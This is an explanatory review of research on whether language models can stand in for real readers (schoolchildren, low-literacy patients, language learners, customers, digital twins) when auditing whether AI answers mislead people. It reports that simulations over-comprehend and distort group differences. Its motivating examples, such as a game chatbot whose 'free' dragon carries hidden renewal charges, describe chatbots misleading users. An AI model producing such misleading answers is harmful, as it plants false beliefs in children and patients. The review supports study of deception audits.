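A simulation that gets the average score wrong could still help an auditor if its item correlation were high. To calculate this correlation, Balog and Bakken found the share of real pupils and the share of simulated pupils who answered each question correctly, then measured how closely the two lists matched. A correlation of 1 means that the shares rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

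The item correlation between the two halves of the real pupils was 0.895, while the personas' item correlations ranged from 0.241 to 0.326. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one list that the other accounts for, so one half of the pupils accounted for about 80% of the differences in question difficulty for the other half, and the best persona accounted for about 11%. Each half supplied only about 48 answers per question on average, so a panel of about 48 children identified the hard questions far better than any of the models did.

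Random guessing, which ignores the text, did better than every persona here too, with an item correlation of 0.409, probably because of the question formats. A guesser gets half of the true-or-false questions right, a third of the questions with three options, and very few of those with several boxes to tick, which the pupils also found much harder than the others. An auditor who reports an item correlation should keep to one question format or report the guesser's figure beside it, because otherwise a correlation of 0.4 that comes from format can look like insight into how children read.

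### Deleting the text

Balog and Bakken's explanation is that a persona prompt changes the role a model plays but leaves it with perfect access to the text. Their remedy takes that access away, in two stages:

1. The model reads the text and writes down a few facts from it in its own words. It may not answer any questions yet.
2. The program deletes the text. The model answers as a typical 10- or 11-year-old, using only the facts it wrote down.

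They tried two versions, meant to match two ways children take tests. In *single-pass reading*, the model writes down four facts before it sees the questions, then answers all of them using only those facts. In *targeted scanning*, it sees one question, searches the text for two relevant facts, answers, and starts again for the next question. The limit of four comes from research on *working memory*, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. The psychologist Nelson Cowan put it at about four items for adults. Two is the fewest facts that let a reader connect two parts of a text.

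The question about Brazil shows why the versions behave differently. A model that keeps only four facts from a page about New Year's traditions in several countries may well drop the colour of the underwear and have to guess, while one that searches for the answer will almost certainly find it.

Single-pass reading cut the gap between the simulated readers' average score and the pupils' from 27–30 percentage points with the personas to 3–13, depending on the model. The divergence fell to 0.086–0.188. Targeted scanning left a gap of 23–28 points but was better at finding the hard questions, with item correlations of 0.285–0.455.

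The best of those figures, 0.455, is about half the figure for real pupils and only slightly above the guesser's 0.409. When comparing only the order of the questions, from easiest to hardest, guessing scores 0.319, and just two of the twelve combinations of model and method did better. Limiting targeted scanning to one fact raised its item correlation further in the two models Balog and Bakken tried it with, but a reader who keeps only one fact can't answer a question that combines several. The remedy mostly fixed the scores and did much less to help an auditor find which sentences cause trouble.

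### What random mistakes can repair

Two easier methods show how little a realistic average score proves. In the first, Balog and Bakken told the model that it was a below-average reader who gets only about two out of three questions right. In the second, they randomly changed the persona's correct answers to wrong ones until the average matched the pupils'. For Llama, this meant changing about 29% of the correct answers. They also tested a variant of single-pass reading in which the model wrote down 12 facts and the program randomly kept four.

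| Method | Llama: gap in average | Llama: divergence | Llama: item correlation | Gemini Flash-Lite: gap in average | Gemini Flash-Lite: divergence | Gemini Flash-Lite: item correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | 27.9 points | 0.679 | 0.241 | 28.5 points | 0.713 | 0.290 |
| Told to get a third wrong | 27.7 | 0.661 | 0.220 | 7.3 | 0.106 | 0.340 |
| Random mistakes added | 0.1 | 0.102 | 0.216 | 0.1 | 0.093 | 0.266 |
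| Single-pass reading | 3.7 | 0.093 | 0.301 | 3.1 | 0.086 | 0.304 |
| Single-pass, random facts kept | 0.4 | 0.084 | 0.304 | 3.0 | 0.100 | 0.316 |
| Targeted scanning | 23.8 | 0.475 | 0.455 | 23.8 | 0.470 | 0.454 |

Balog and Bakken write that neither of the simpler methods reproduced the pupils' spread of scores, but in their own figures random mistakes came almost as close as single-pass reading did. Each pupil in the study answered about 30 questions. If everyone had the same 68.7% chance of getting each one right, luck alone would spread their scores with a standard deviation of √(0.687 × 0.313 ÷ 30), or about 8 percentage points. A realistic spread is therefore easy to produce once the average is right, and is weak evidence that the simulation reads like a child.

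Adding random mistakes to a simulated reader does not reproduce which items real readers find hard. When Balog and Bakken compared only the order of difficulty, the correlation fell to 0.065 for Llama and 0.090 for Gemini. In an audit, the differences between items would matter more than the average. Suppose one chatbot answer misleads 55% of ten-year-olds and another misleads 5%. An auditor who knows from earlier research that the average is about 30% could add random mistakes to a near-perfect simulated reader until its average matched. The simulated rate would then be about 30% for both answers, and the company would not know which one to rewrite.

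Llama did not follow the instruction to get a third of the questions wrong. Gemini did, and its item correlation was then slightly higher than with single-pass reading. But the auditor has to know the real error rate to write such a prompt, and for a new group of readers, the audit is usually meant to measure that rate.

The random-facts variant did about as well as the original, which suggests that the improvement comes from how few facts the model keeps and depends little on which ones. Real children don't forget at random. They skip long sentences, or remember a joke but forget the condition attached to it.

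### From school texts to chatbot answers

Balog and Bakken acknowledge that their model still chooses sensible facts, copies them accurately and rules out implausible options as a clever adult would. They also note that it doesn't simulate boredom or fatigue. The pupils were all Norwegian, and their classes took part because teachers signed up.

The study scored each answer as right or wrong and did not compare which wrong answers the pupils and the models chose. This limit matters only for a deception audit, where the misled rate measures how often readers form one particular false belief. A simulated child could match the pupils' error rate while holding different false beliefs.

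A bigger problem is that the text is so short. The game chatbot's reply about the dragon ("for free, subject to renewal charges after seven days") contains about three facts, so a simulated child who can remember four will keep all of them, including the charge. The method makes a model forget, but an eight-year-old who misreads that reply usually does so because he or she doesn't know what "subject to renewal charges" means.

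The results are more encouraging for the 82 questions that required pupils to draw a conclusion from several parts of the text or judge it as a whole. On these, targeted scanning reached item correlations of 0.556 with Llama and 0.594 with Gemini, compared with 0.279 and 0.405 for the personas. Misleading texts often work by implication, so these questions are closer to what an auditor would ask. However, Balog and Bakken give no figure for guessing on this subset, and guessing did surprisingly well on the full set.

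The two aims also conflict. When Balog and Bakken let the single-pass model keep more facts, its scores moved away from the pupils' while its item correlation held steady or rose. An auditor would have to decide in advance whether the simulation should estimate the share of readers misled or rank answers, and choose the settings accordingly.

### Why models can't read badly on request

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the problem a "curse of knowledge". People who know something well find it hard to imagine not knowing it, and models seem to have an extreme form of the same difficulty. Li and colleagues tested more than 20 models on four sets of exam questions whose difficulty was known from real test-takers. In one condition, a model was given a question with its correct answer and estimated how hard students would find it. In another, it answered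 the question itself, with or without instructions to act as a weak, average or strong student.

Questions that were hard for people were often trivial for the models, and telling the models to act as weak students did little to change that. The models' estimates of difficulty correlated only weakly with real difficulty (0.28 on average), clustered in a narrow range and made the questions look too easy. The models' own mistakes matched human difficulty even less well.

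This comparison suggests that an auditor may learn more by asking a model "How many ten-year-olds would misunderstand this?" than by telling it to pretend to be a ten-year-old. Averaging a model's estimates over several imagined student levels also helped, raising the average correlation to 0.35. The correlation for the best model, GPT-4.1, rose from 0.44 to 0.51.

Li and colleagues also found that the models agreed more with each other than with people. If an auditor runs the same test on three companies' models and gets the same answer each time, the models may simply share a mistake. Newer models were not reliably better. Before the averaging, GPT-5 scored 0.34, lower than GPT-4.1. Together with Balog and Bakken's results, this gives little reason to expect that the next, more capable model will simulate a child better without special training.

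American school tests point the same way. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, gave 11 models 489 questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US government test taken in grades 4, 8 and 12; 240 of the questions tested reading. They placed models and pupils on one scale with a standard formula from educational testing, the Rasch model:

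chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(difficulty − ability)).

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. Once each question's difficulty has been set from pupils' results, a model's answers show what percentage of pupils it would outperform. An accurate simulation of the average pupil should outperform 50% of them.

Without a persona, strong models scored well above that in every grade. Srivatsa and colleagues then tried three prompts. In the simplest, they told the model to act as an average student in a given grade. In the next, they asked it to consider what such a student would choose and why. In the most elaborate, they had it decide first whether an average student would get the question right and, if not, pick the most plausible wrong answer. The prompts changed the scores, but no combination of model and prompt matched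 the average student across both subjects and all three grades.

Some weak models came close to the average by accident, but they may still be poor stand-ins for a child. A weak model may fail because the passage is long or because it mishandles the format, and neither has much to do with why a nine-year-old fails. The government publishes the share of pupils who chose each wrong option, so an auditor could give a simulated reader the same questions and check whether it tends to choose the same ones.

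### Acting seven years old

Reading is only one of the abilities that change with age. Researchers use the term *cognitive age alignment* for whether an AI system told to act a certain age performs like people of that age. *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ten web tasks modelled on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, a widely used intelligence test. The tasks cover vocabulary, reasoning with pictures, memory for numbers and speed.

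Telling a model its age had no consistent effect on its score. GPT-5.4 scored 0.53 out of 1 as a seven-year-old, 0.49 as a ten-year-old, 0.46 as a thirteen-year-old and 0.52 as a sixteen-year-old. As a seven-year-old, it got everything right on the two memory tasks, which put it more than five standard deviations above the norm for that age, but its visual reasoning was two standard deviations below the norm. Lowering every ability by the same amount therefore wouldn't correct over-comprehension, because it would push visual reasoning even further below the norm.

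Shen and colleagues got a better age trend by giving the models detailed limits on vocabulary, memory and reasoning, derived from recordings and writings of real children. GPT-5.4's scores then rose with age, from 0.41 for ages 6 to 8 to 0.50 for ages 15 to 17. But the youngest version still had a near-perfect memory for numbers. The two open-weight models they tried showed no clear age trend even with the limits.

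Shen and colleagues compared the models with real children only indirectly, by converting the models' scores with norm tables from the original test, which children had taken under a trained examiner. They did not compare the models with children who had done the web tasks. A rising trend shows that the model responds to the age it is given, but does not show that it performs like a child of that age.

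### Hospital discharge notes

There is much less evidence on adults who read poorly. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication*, compared 96 people from Prolific with a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Each person read part of a *discharge note*, the document that tells patients leaving hospital what to do next, and answered ten questions about it. The model answered the same questions after being given a prompt such as "you are someone who has never received a college degree".

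On eight questions about the content of the notes, the model agreed with people who had a degree 88% of the time and with people without one 72%. Guessing would have produced about 28% agreement. At first sight, these results are far better than the Norwegian ones, but they suggest that simulations work best for the readers an auditor worries about least.

Both interpretations need caution. Four notes with eight questions each give 32 comparisons, so the two figures are consistent with 28 and 23 matches, a difference of only five answers. Ma and colleagues also tried prompts that gave only the person's sex, and agreement was 97% for men but 44% for women. Men and women seem unlikely to read a discharge note so differently, so the figures probably depend heavily on a few answers.

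Another weakness is that several questions asked people whether they knew something, which, as with children, is a poor way to find out whether they have understood. For example, one asked "Do you know the names of all your medications?" These questions offered the answers "yes", "I don't know" and "not provided". A patient who has confused two drugs will say yes. The model will also say yes, and the study will count the two as agreeing.

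The model's mistakes are more informative than its agreement rate. It rated both long notes as easy to understand and never chose "somewhat difficult" or "extremely difficult" for the one with difficult language, though 30% of the people did. On three of the questions with the highest agreement, it never answered "I don't know", though some people did. When a question asked what the patient should avoid, people often said they didn't know, while the model tended to pick strenuous exercise, which is sensible advice for almost anyone leaving hospital. A model that fills gaps with general knowledge will make an unclear note look clearer than it is.

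This early experiment used few people and a model that is now more than three years old. Its signs of over-comprehension agree with the larger, newer study of Norwegian pupils. The gap it found between education levels still needs to be tested with many more notes, questions that have right and wrong answers, and a reading test instead of a question about degrees.

Adding more information about a person doesn't always help. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, prompts that described how often someone saw a doctor produced agreement of under 50%. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) describes a test of six models against real high-school students' ratings of feedback on biology questions. Adding details of a student's personality and examples of their earlier ratings improved the simulation of that student, but more often than not it didn't make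 the group results more consistent, and an audit depends on group results. Ratings are also opinions, so this test provides little evidence about comprehension.

### Simulated patients with low health literacy

In *DischargeBench*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) had eight AI models explain discharge plans to simulated patients in 320 cases based on real hospital records. Half of the patients had low *health literacy* (the ability to understand and use medical information). After each conversation, the simulated patient answered six questions about its care. Patients scored 0.72 out of 1 for comprehension with the best model. Distrustful patients scored lowest with every model. With GPT-5.5, they scored 0.53, compared with 0.80 for neutral patients.

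Two emergency doctors talked to 48 of the simulated patients and agreed at least 91% of the time that a patient fitted its description. For health literacy, they judged whether the patient's language matched the assigned level, but a simulated patient can say "my chest feels heavy" instead of "chest tightness" and still understand every word the chatbot says. Jang and colleagues say they have not checked the simulation against real patient encounters, and they recommend it only as a first screening before human tests.

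The simulated patient is likely to understand more than a real one would, because it has the full conversation available when it answers, while a real patient has to remember it. The persona prompt for low health literacy hides this over-comprehension by describing the mistakes to make, such as misinterpreting how often to take a dose. If the simulated patient then gets a dose wrong, the auditor learns that the model can follow instructions, but not how many real patients would make the same mistake.

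The records covered only patients aged 18 to 65 without dementia or a recorded psychiatric disorder, and the simulation assumed fluent English, so this study also leaves out older patients and non-native speakers.

Educational researchers have often not compared simulated learners with real people. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) cites a review of simulated learners covering 2010 to 2019, in which almost half of the studies reported no formal validation.

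### Language learners who write badly but read well

Models can write convincing beginner's English, but this doesn't show that they can read like beginners, because the two tasks have little in common. A model can write like a learner by reproducing errors that appear in its training data, such as a missing article or a misspelled word. To misread like one, it has to understand a sentence, work out which part a learner would miss, and answer as if it had missed that part too. It also has few examples of learners' misreadings to learn from, because people seldom write down what they have misunderstood.

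Most of the research concerns writing or speech. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) inserted typical learners' errors into translation requests, such as "Tranzlate dhiss". They based the errors on studies of how people write, and found that misspellings harmed the results more than simplified phrasing did. A company can use this method to check whether its system copes with a learner's question, but not whether the learner would understand the reply. *Can LLMs Simulate L2-English Dialogue?* (2025) also concerns the English that models produce when they imitate non-native speakers.

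Work on young children's speech has the same limit, but it includes a good check against real people. *Benchmarking LLMs for Mimicking Child-Caregiver Language in Interaction* (Liu and Fourtassi, 2024) compared two models with transcripts of 40 real conversations between adults and children aged two to five. When replying to a single remark, the models came fairly close to the real speakers in word choice and sentence structure. In longer conversations between a simulated child and a simulated parent, the simulated child began to use longer and more complex sentences than real children do.

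Prompts that set a language level also seem to lose their effect during a conversation. *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2025) tested small open models prompted to tutor beginner, intermediate or advanced learners of Spanish. The tutors' language differed by level at first, but the differences shrank over nine turns. The simulated student was told only that it was learning Spanish, and no human learners took part. If a simulated reader drifts the same way, it will understand more at the end of a long conversation than at the start, without having learned anything.

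The closest evidence on reading comes from one of Li and colleagues' four question sets, which contains 793 reading questions from Cambridge exams for English learners, with difficulty levels based on real test-takers. The best correlation between a model's estimates and the real difficulty was 0.52, which GPT-5 reached when its estimates were averaged over imagined students at several levels. Without averaging, its correlation was 0.36. Such a model could help an auditor guess which passages learners will find hard. But exam questions have clear right answers, and the imagined students differed in ability, not in their first language. A Korean speaker and a Spanish speaker with the same exam result may stumble over different sentences, so an auditor would still have to ask them to find out which ones.

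## Simulated users and digital twins checked against the people they stand for

Unlike pupils in a reading test, who all see the same text, people who use a chatbot write their own messages, choose their follow-up questions and decide when they have an answer. Their resulting beliefs depend partly on what they typed and how much they already trusted the chatbot. Researchers have compared simulated users with real customers in such conversations, and digital twins' survey answers with those of the people they copy. Few of these studies measured false beliefs, but they show how well models imitate the behaviour and opinions of particular groups.

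### Real and simulated customers of an online shop

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used the retail part of τ-Bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks for AI agents. In one task, a customer wants to exchange a 500 ml water bottle for a 1,000 ml one and will accept a different material if necessary. The agent can look up and change orders. A program counts the task as a success if the shop's final records are correct and the agent has told the customer everything required. Developers normally have a language model play the customer.

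Seshadri and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent throughout. They first had GPT-4o also play the customer, running each task five times, and chose 18 tasks, three at each of six success rates from 0% to 100%. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each did four of these tasks through a chat window. Most groups had about 40 people.

The agent succeeded in 45.2% of tasks with American customers and 50% with simulated ones. These averages are close, but they hide large errors in opposite directions. Seshadri and colleagues therefore used a *calibration error*, which compares real and simulated customers separately at each level of difficulty:

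calibration error = Σ *w* × |*h* − *s*|

Here *h* is the success rate with human customers at one level, *s* is the rate with simulated customers, and *w* is the share of the human conversations at that level. Americans succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where simulated customers never did, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where simulated customers succeeded 60% of the time. The gaps are 30.8 and 21.0 points, so the calibration error for these two levels is 25.9 points if they count equally. The plain averages differ by only 4.9 points. Across all six levels, the calibration error for Americans was 15.1 points.

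Part of this error probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. If a simulated customer has a one-in-five chance of completing a task, it will fail all five runs about a third of the time, and the task will be counted as one it never completes. A fresh set of runs with the same simulated customer would therefore also show some calibration error. But everyone's tasks came from the same 18, so the sorting can't easily explain why the error was larger for some groups than for others.

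### Dialect, age and country

The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

| Age | Agent's success, Standard | Agent's success, AAVE | Calibration error, Standard | Calibration error, AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |
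| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.7 | 20.3 |

Testing the agent only on simulated customers would have given a success rate of 50%, which is almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but more than ten points too high for AAVE speakers. After adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, Seshadri and colleagues found that the odds of success were still about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English as for AAVE speakers. Because the two groups also differed in race, the study can't show how much of the gap is due to dialect.

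The gap in the agent's success between the dialects grew with age, from 8 points in the youngest group to 19 in the oldest. The calibration error did not grow in the same way. Among AAVE speakers, it was only slightly higher in the oldest group, which had just 22 people, than in the youngest. Chance inflates this measure because errors in opposite directions can't cancel out, and the effect is larger in small groups. With 22 people doing four tasks each, even a perfect simulation would have a calibration error of about 6 points by chance, compared with about 5 points for 40 people. An error of 20.5 points is well above that, but a difference of one or two points between age groups means little.

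In the other three countries, Seshadri and colleagues recruited only people aged 18 to 34. The agent succeeded on 46.2% of tasks in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. The calibration errors were 18.9, 15.6 and 17.6 respectively, somewhat higher than the 13.0 for young speakers of Standard American English, though some of the difference could be chance in groups of this size.

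All the participants described themselves as at least proficient in English, so the study compares varieties of English among confident speakers and provides little evidence about people who would need to look up a word like "refund". Its entry requirements excluded the non-native speakers an auditor would worry about most, as did those of the drug-label and simplified-text studies.

### Customers who rarely misunderstand

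Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with human customers and 45 with simulated ones to see who had caused each failure. Human customers were responsible for 62.2% of the failures in their conversations, compared with 40.0% for simulated customers. The human customers were vague, misunderstood the agent or did only part of what the task required. Simulated customers followed their instructions more precisely, so a larger share of their failed conversations was the agent's fault.

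Simulated customers also asked questions (in 18.8% of messages, against 9.8%) and used polite words such as "please" (39.2% against 19.9%) about twice as often as people did. The extra questions could matter in a deception audit, because each one gives a chatbot a chance to correct a misleading impression. A simulated child might ask what "subject to renewal charges" means before adding the dragon, while a real child might add it without asking.

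Changing the simulated customer's instructions reduced the calibration error for some groups and raised it for others. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to limit polite phrases, the error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indians, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. When they gave the customer a local first name and a home city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai, the error fell by 7.9 points for Indians, hardly changed for Nigerians and rose by 8.6 for Kenyans. Auditors therefore can't assume that adding a nationality to a persona prompt makes the simulation more accurate.

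The agent's success rate also depends on which model simulates the customer. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

### Whether people rely on an AI answer

*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, October 2026) is the closest match to a deception audit. It uses simulated users to repeat an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I., in which Zhou and colleagues showed 50 people trivia questions and only the first few words of an AI agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure it's". People chose whether to rely on the agent or look up the answer themselves. The 90 questions covered five subjects, including college mathematics, philosophy and law.

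The table shows how often people and three of the models relied on the agent, averaged over the five subjects.

| Wording of the answer | People | Mistral Small | Qwen 72B | Phi 3.5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 87% | 43% | 35% | 93% |
| Moderately confident | 54% | 33% | 22% | 93% |
| Unsure | 9% | 11% | under 1% | 77% |

Mistral Small came closest to the human rates but was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points across the 15 combinations of subject and wording. Confident wording raised people's reliance by 77 points compared with unsure wording, but raised Mistral Small's by only 32. An audit would need to get this difference right, because a simulation like this one would greatly underestimate how many people act on a wrong dose that a chatbot states with complete confidence.

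Phi 3.5 mini made the opposite mistake and relied on most of the answers that began with an admission of doubt. A very small model, Qwen 0.5B, never relied on the agent. The direction of the error depends on the model, so an auditor can't fix it with a standard correction.

Three of the larger models ranked the 15 combinations in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. But ranking them only by the strength of the wording, on the obvious assumption that people rely more on an agent that sounds certain, gives a correlation of 0.94. The models were worse at predicting how reliance differs between subjects. On average, Mistral Small misjudged these differences by 8.3 points. Assuming that the subject makes no difference gives an error of 4.6 points, and repeating the experiment with 50 new people would give one of about 3.5.

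Wang and Hu also told some models that they were people with particular habits, such as checking answers or often using chat assistants. For Phi 3.5 mini, this reduced the average error in the reliance rates from 37.8 to 20.0 points but increased the error in the differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2.

Wang and Hu tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, well below the best models available in October 2026. Zhou and colleagues had not published individual participants' choices or the wording attached to each question, so Wang and Hu had to reconstruct part of the design. The human results do not separate older people from younger people, or good readers from poor ones. Someone who relies on an answer is not necessarily wrong, because the answer may be correct. An auditor could adapt the experiment by showing people complete answers, some of them misleading, and asking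 what they would do next.

### Digital twins and the people they copy

Digital twins draw on a real person's earlier answers, so they should require less guesswork than persona prompts. Investors have quickly backed the idea, and one company that builds such simulations has raised $100 million.

The broadest test is *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, by Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025). The twins came from a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans who had each answered over 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and preferences. Peng and colleagues invited the same people to join 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them did. The studies had 164 outcomes in all, on subjects such as privacy, hiring algorithms, hidden fees and the sharing of false news. GPT-4.1 received each person's earlier answers and predicted their answers in the new studies.

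To measure accuracy, the researchers divided the difference between the person's answer and the twin's by the length of the scale and subtracted the result from 1. If a person chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chooses 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers for each outcome, which is high if the twins of people who gave high answers did so too.

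| Information about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None; random answers without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None; GPT-4.1 alone | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 higher than the 0.629 that random answers score. The hundreds of extra answers barely improved on the accuracy the model achieved with 14 facts such as age, income and education. They did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people.

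The correlation can rise while the accuracy stays the same. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds answer 2 and 4 on a question about how much control they have over their lives. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, and the twins might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but the twins put the two people in the right order.

Part of the difficulty is that people are hard to predict. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 people's answers to the same question it had to predict, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. Other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not significantly outperform GPT-4.1 as the basis for the twins.

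An auditor can estimate the share of readers who are misled without predicting each individual correctly, as long as the errors cancel out across the group. These twins' errors often didn't cancel out. The twins' average answer differed significantly from the human average for 105 of the 164 outcomes, and the typical difference was about a third of a standard deviation.

### The case for twins built from interviews

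Joon Sung Park and colleagues had reported much better results in 2024. They interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts. The resulting twins reached 85% accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The review *AI Awareness* (2025) adds that this approach reduced demographic biases.

The 85% is a relative figure. People don't always give the same answers when they take a survey twice, so Park and colleagues divided the twins' accuracy by the people's consistency with themselves. For example, if people matched 80% of their own earlier answers and the twins matched 68%, the relative accuracy would be 68 ÷ 80 = 85%. This adjustment is reasonable, since no simulation should have to predict a person better than that person's own earlier answers do. But the resulting figure is higher than the share of answers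 the twins got right.

Peng and colleagues reply that Park's data are not public and that outsiders can't tell how much the interviews overlapped with the survey questions. If someone talks about religion for ten minutes, it is easy to predict their answer on church attendance. Peng and colleagues add that they calculated each correlation across all the people who answered one question, whereas Park and colleagues calculated theirs across all the questions one person answered.

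The first method can give a high correlation even if the twins are all alike. Nearly everyone would agree that hospitals should be clean and disagree that telephone fraud is harmless. A twin that reproduces only these shared views will match each person's pattern of answers well without distinguishing one person from another. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) calculated both kinds of correlation for several newer models. Correlations across questions were medium to large, while most of those across people were below 0.30. Park's result and Peng's can therefore both be correct. The second method is more informative for an audit, because the auditor has to find out which readers an answer misleads.

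### Better-educated twins and perfect consumers

Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and religious habits. The main text shows these differences in plots of a statistical model's predictions but doesn't give a number for the education or income gap. In the small study of hospital discharge notes, GPT-4 also matched people with a degree more often than people without one.

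The sample may understate the problem. Everyone in it had joined an online panel and completed questionnaires that took about two and a half hours on average. Someone who finds a page of text exhausting is unlikely to have done that, so the less-educated people in the study were probably better readers than the low-literacy adults in the naloxone study.

The twins were also too rational. On questions with a correct answer, such as those about fees and surcharges in the marketplace, they scored much higher than the people they stood for. Simulated schoolchildren also comprehend too much, but the twins had this problem even though each was given the person's own scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

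Two experiments tested whether digital twins share most people's tendency to keep the default, the option a form has already selected. In a new experiment on green energy plans, the human participants showed this tendency and their twins did not. In a repeat of a famous experiment on organ donation, the twins strongly tended to accept the default, but the human participants did not. The twins seem to have reproduced the published result instead of predicting what these people would do. An auditor may therefore see simulated customers fall for a well-known sales trick, as the textbooks describe, and wrongly conclude that they will also fall for a new one.

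Zhang and Ma found similar gaps. Depending on the model, their twins reproduced between 5 and 11 of 16 effects that the human participants had shown. One experiment tested whether an irrelevant number would influence people's estimates of how many countries are in Africa. Three of the models usually gave the correct answer, 54. In a scenario about a vaccine, about 45% of people typically refuse it, but with five of the models only 0.2% to 9.4% of twins did. None of the three DeepSeek models tested reproduced the effect of describing the same choice as a gain or a loss. That effect swayed both doctors and patients in the lung cancer experiment, so an audit that used these twins to test a clinical chatbot would miss it.

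### Differences between groups that people don't have

A simulation can also invent or exaggerate differences between groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested four models on two large surveys, the American General Social Survey and the World Values Survey (63 countries in their analysis). They gave each model a person's demographic details and a question, then compared its answer with the person's own.

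They also compared the models with a simple table that gives the most common answer among people with similar details. A simulation that can't beat such a table adds no information about individuals. On the American questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time and no model did better. On the international questions, the table was right 38.8% of the time, compared with 17.0% to 24.9% for the models when they had to give a single answer.

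To see whether the models exaggerated the role of demographics, Chen and colleagues used a measure called eta-squared:

η² = variation between groups ÷ total variation

The measure is 0 if knowing someone's group doesn't help predict their answer and 1 if the group determines the answer. Suppose an AI output misleads 30% of poor readers and 20% of good ones, and the two groups are equally large. Reading ability then accounts for 1.3% of the variation in who holds the false belief. If a simulation puts the rates at 70% and 10%, the figure rises to 37.5%.

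The models made errors of this kind and often larger ones. Among real Americans, political views accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks, while in one simulation they accounted for about 67%. The international survey asked whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people. Real respondents' answers differed by less than 5 percentage points between education levels, while the answers Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulated differed by 74.

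Part of the exaggeration may come from asking for one answer per person. If 55% of poor readers and 45% of good readers hold a false belief, the best single guess is that each poor reader holds it and each good reader doesn't. A model that always made the best guess would turn a 10-point gap into a 100-point gap. But the exaggeration also appeared when the models gave a probability for each answer, so asking for a single answer can't be the whole explanation.

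Asking for probabilities did bring the overall totals closer to the real ones. On the American questions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the simulated and real answers fell from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023, where 0 is a perfect match. Estimates also did better than role-play in Li and colleagues' exam results. A model's estimate for a whole population can thus be fairly accurate even if its estimates for the groups within that population are badly distorted.

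Chen and colleagues checked which demographic group was most extreme on each question. Sonnet 4.6 picked the wrong group in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. If a simulation of misled readers made the same mistake, an auditor might recruit an expensive panel of over-75s when the people at risk were young adults who read poorly. More capable models did no better, and Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated the effect of demographics more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. However, these surveys measured opinions, and education should affect how well people understand a text more than it affects opinions such as trust in banks.

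### Why models get groups wrong

One explanation is that models learn about many groups mostly from outsiders. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) point out that text on the internet rarely states who wrote it. Text that names a group may well come from someone outside it. A blind woman who posts a recipe doesn't usually mention that she is blind, so a model told to answer as a blind person will draw heavily on what others say about blindness, in articles for example.

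They tested this with 3,200 people and four models from 2023. Some people answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then checked which set of answers was closer to the models' answers. When GPT-4 answered a question on immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. When asked what it is like to belong to a given group, the models gave answers closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and in 23 of 24 for White people.

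The same mechanism could easily affect the groups in a deception audit. Adults who struggle to read probably write little online, but teachers, doctors and charities write a lot about them. A model may therefore imitate the confused patient described in a training leaflet, who asks what "hypertension" means, instead of a real patient who is sure it means being too tense.

The second explanation is that language models learn by predicting the next word, which Wang and colleagues argue favors the most likely answer over less common ones. A model asked to speak as a woman will tend to give the answer most typical of women in its training data, and differences within the group, such as those between Black and White women, disappear.

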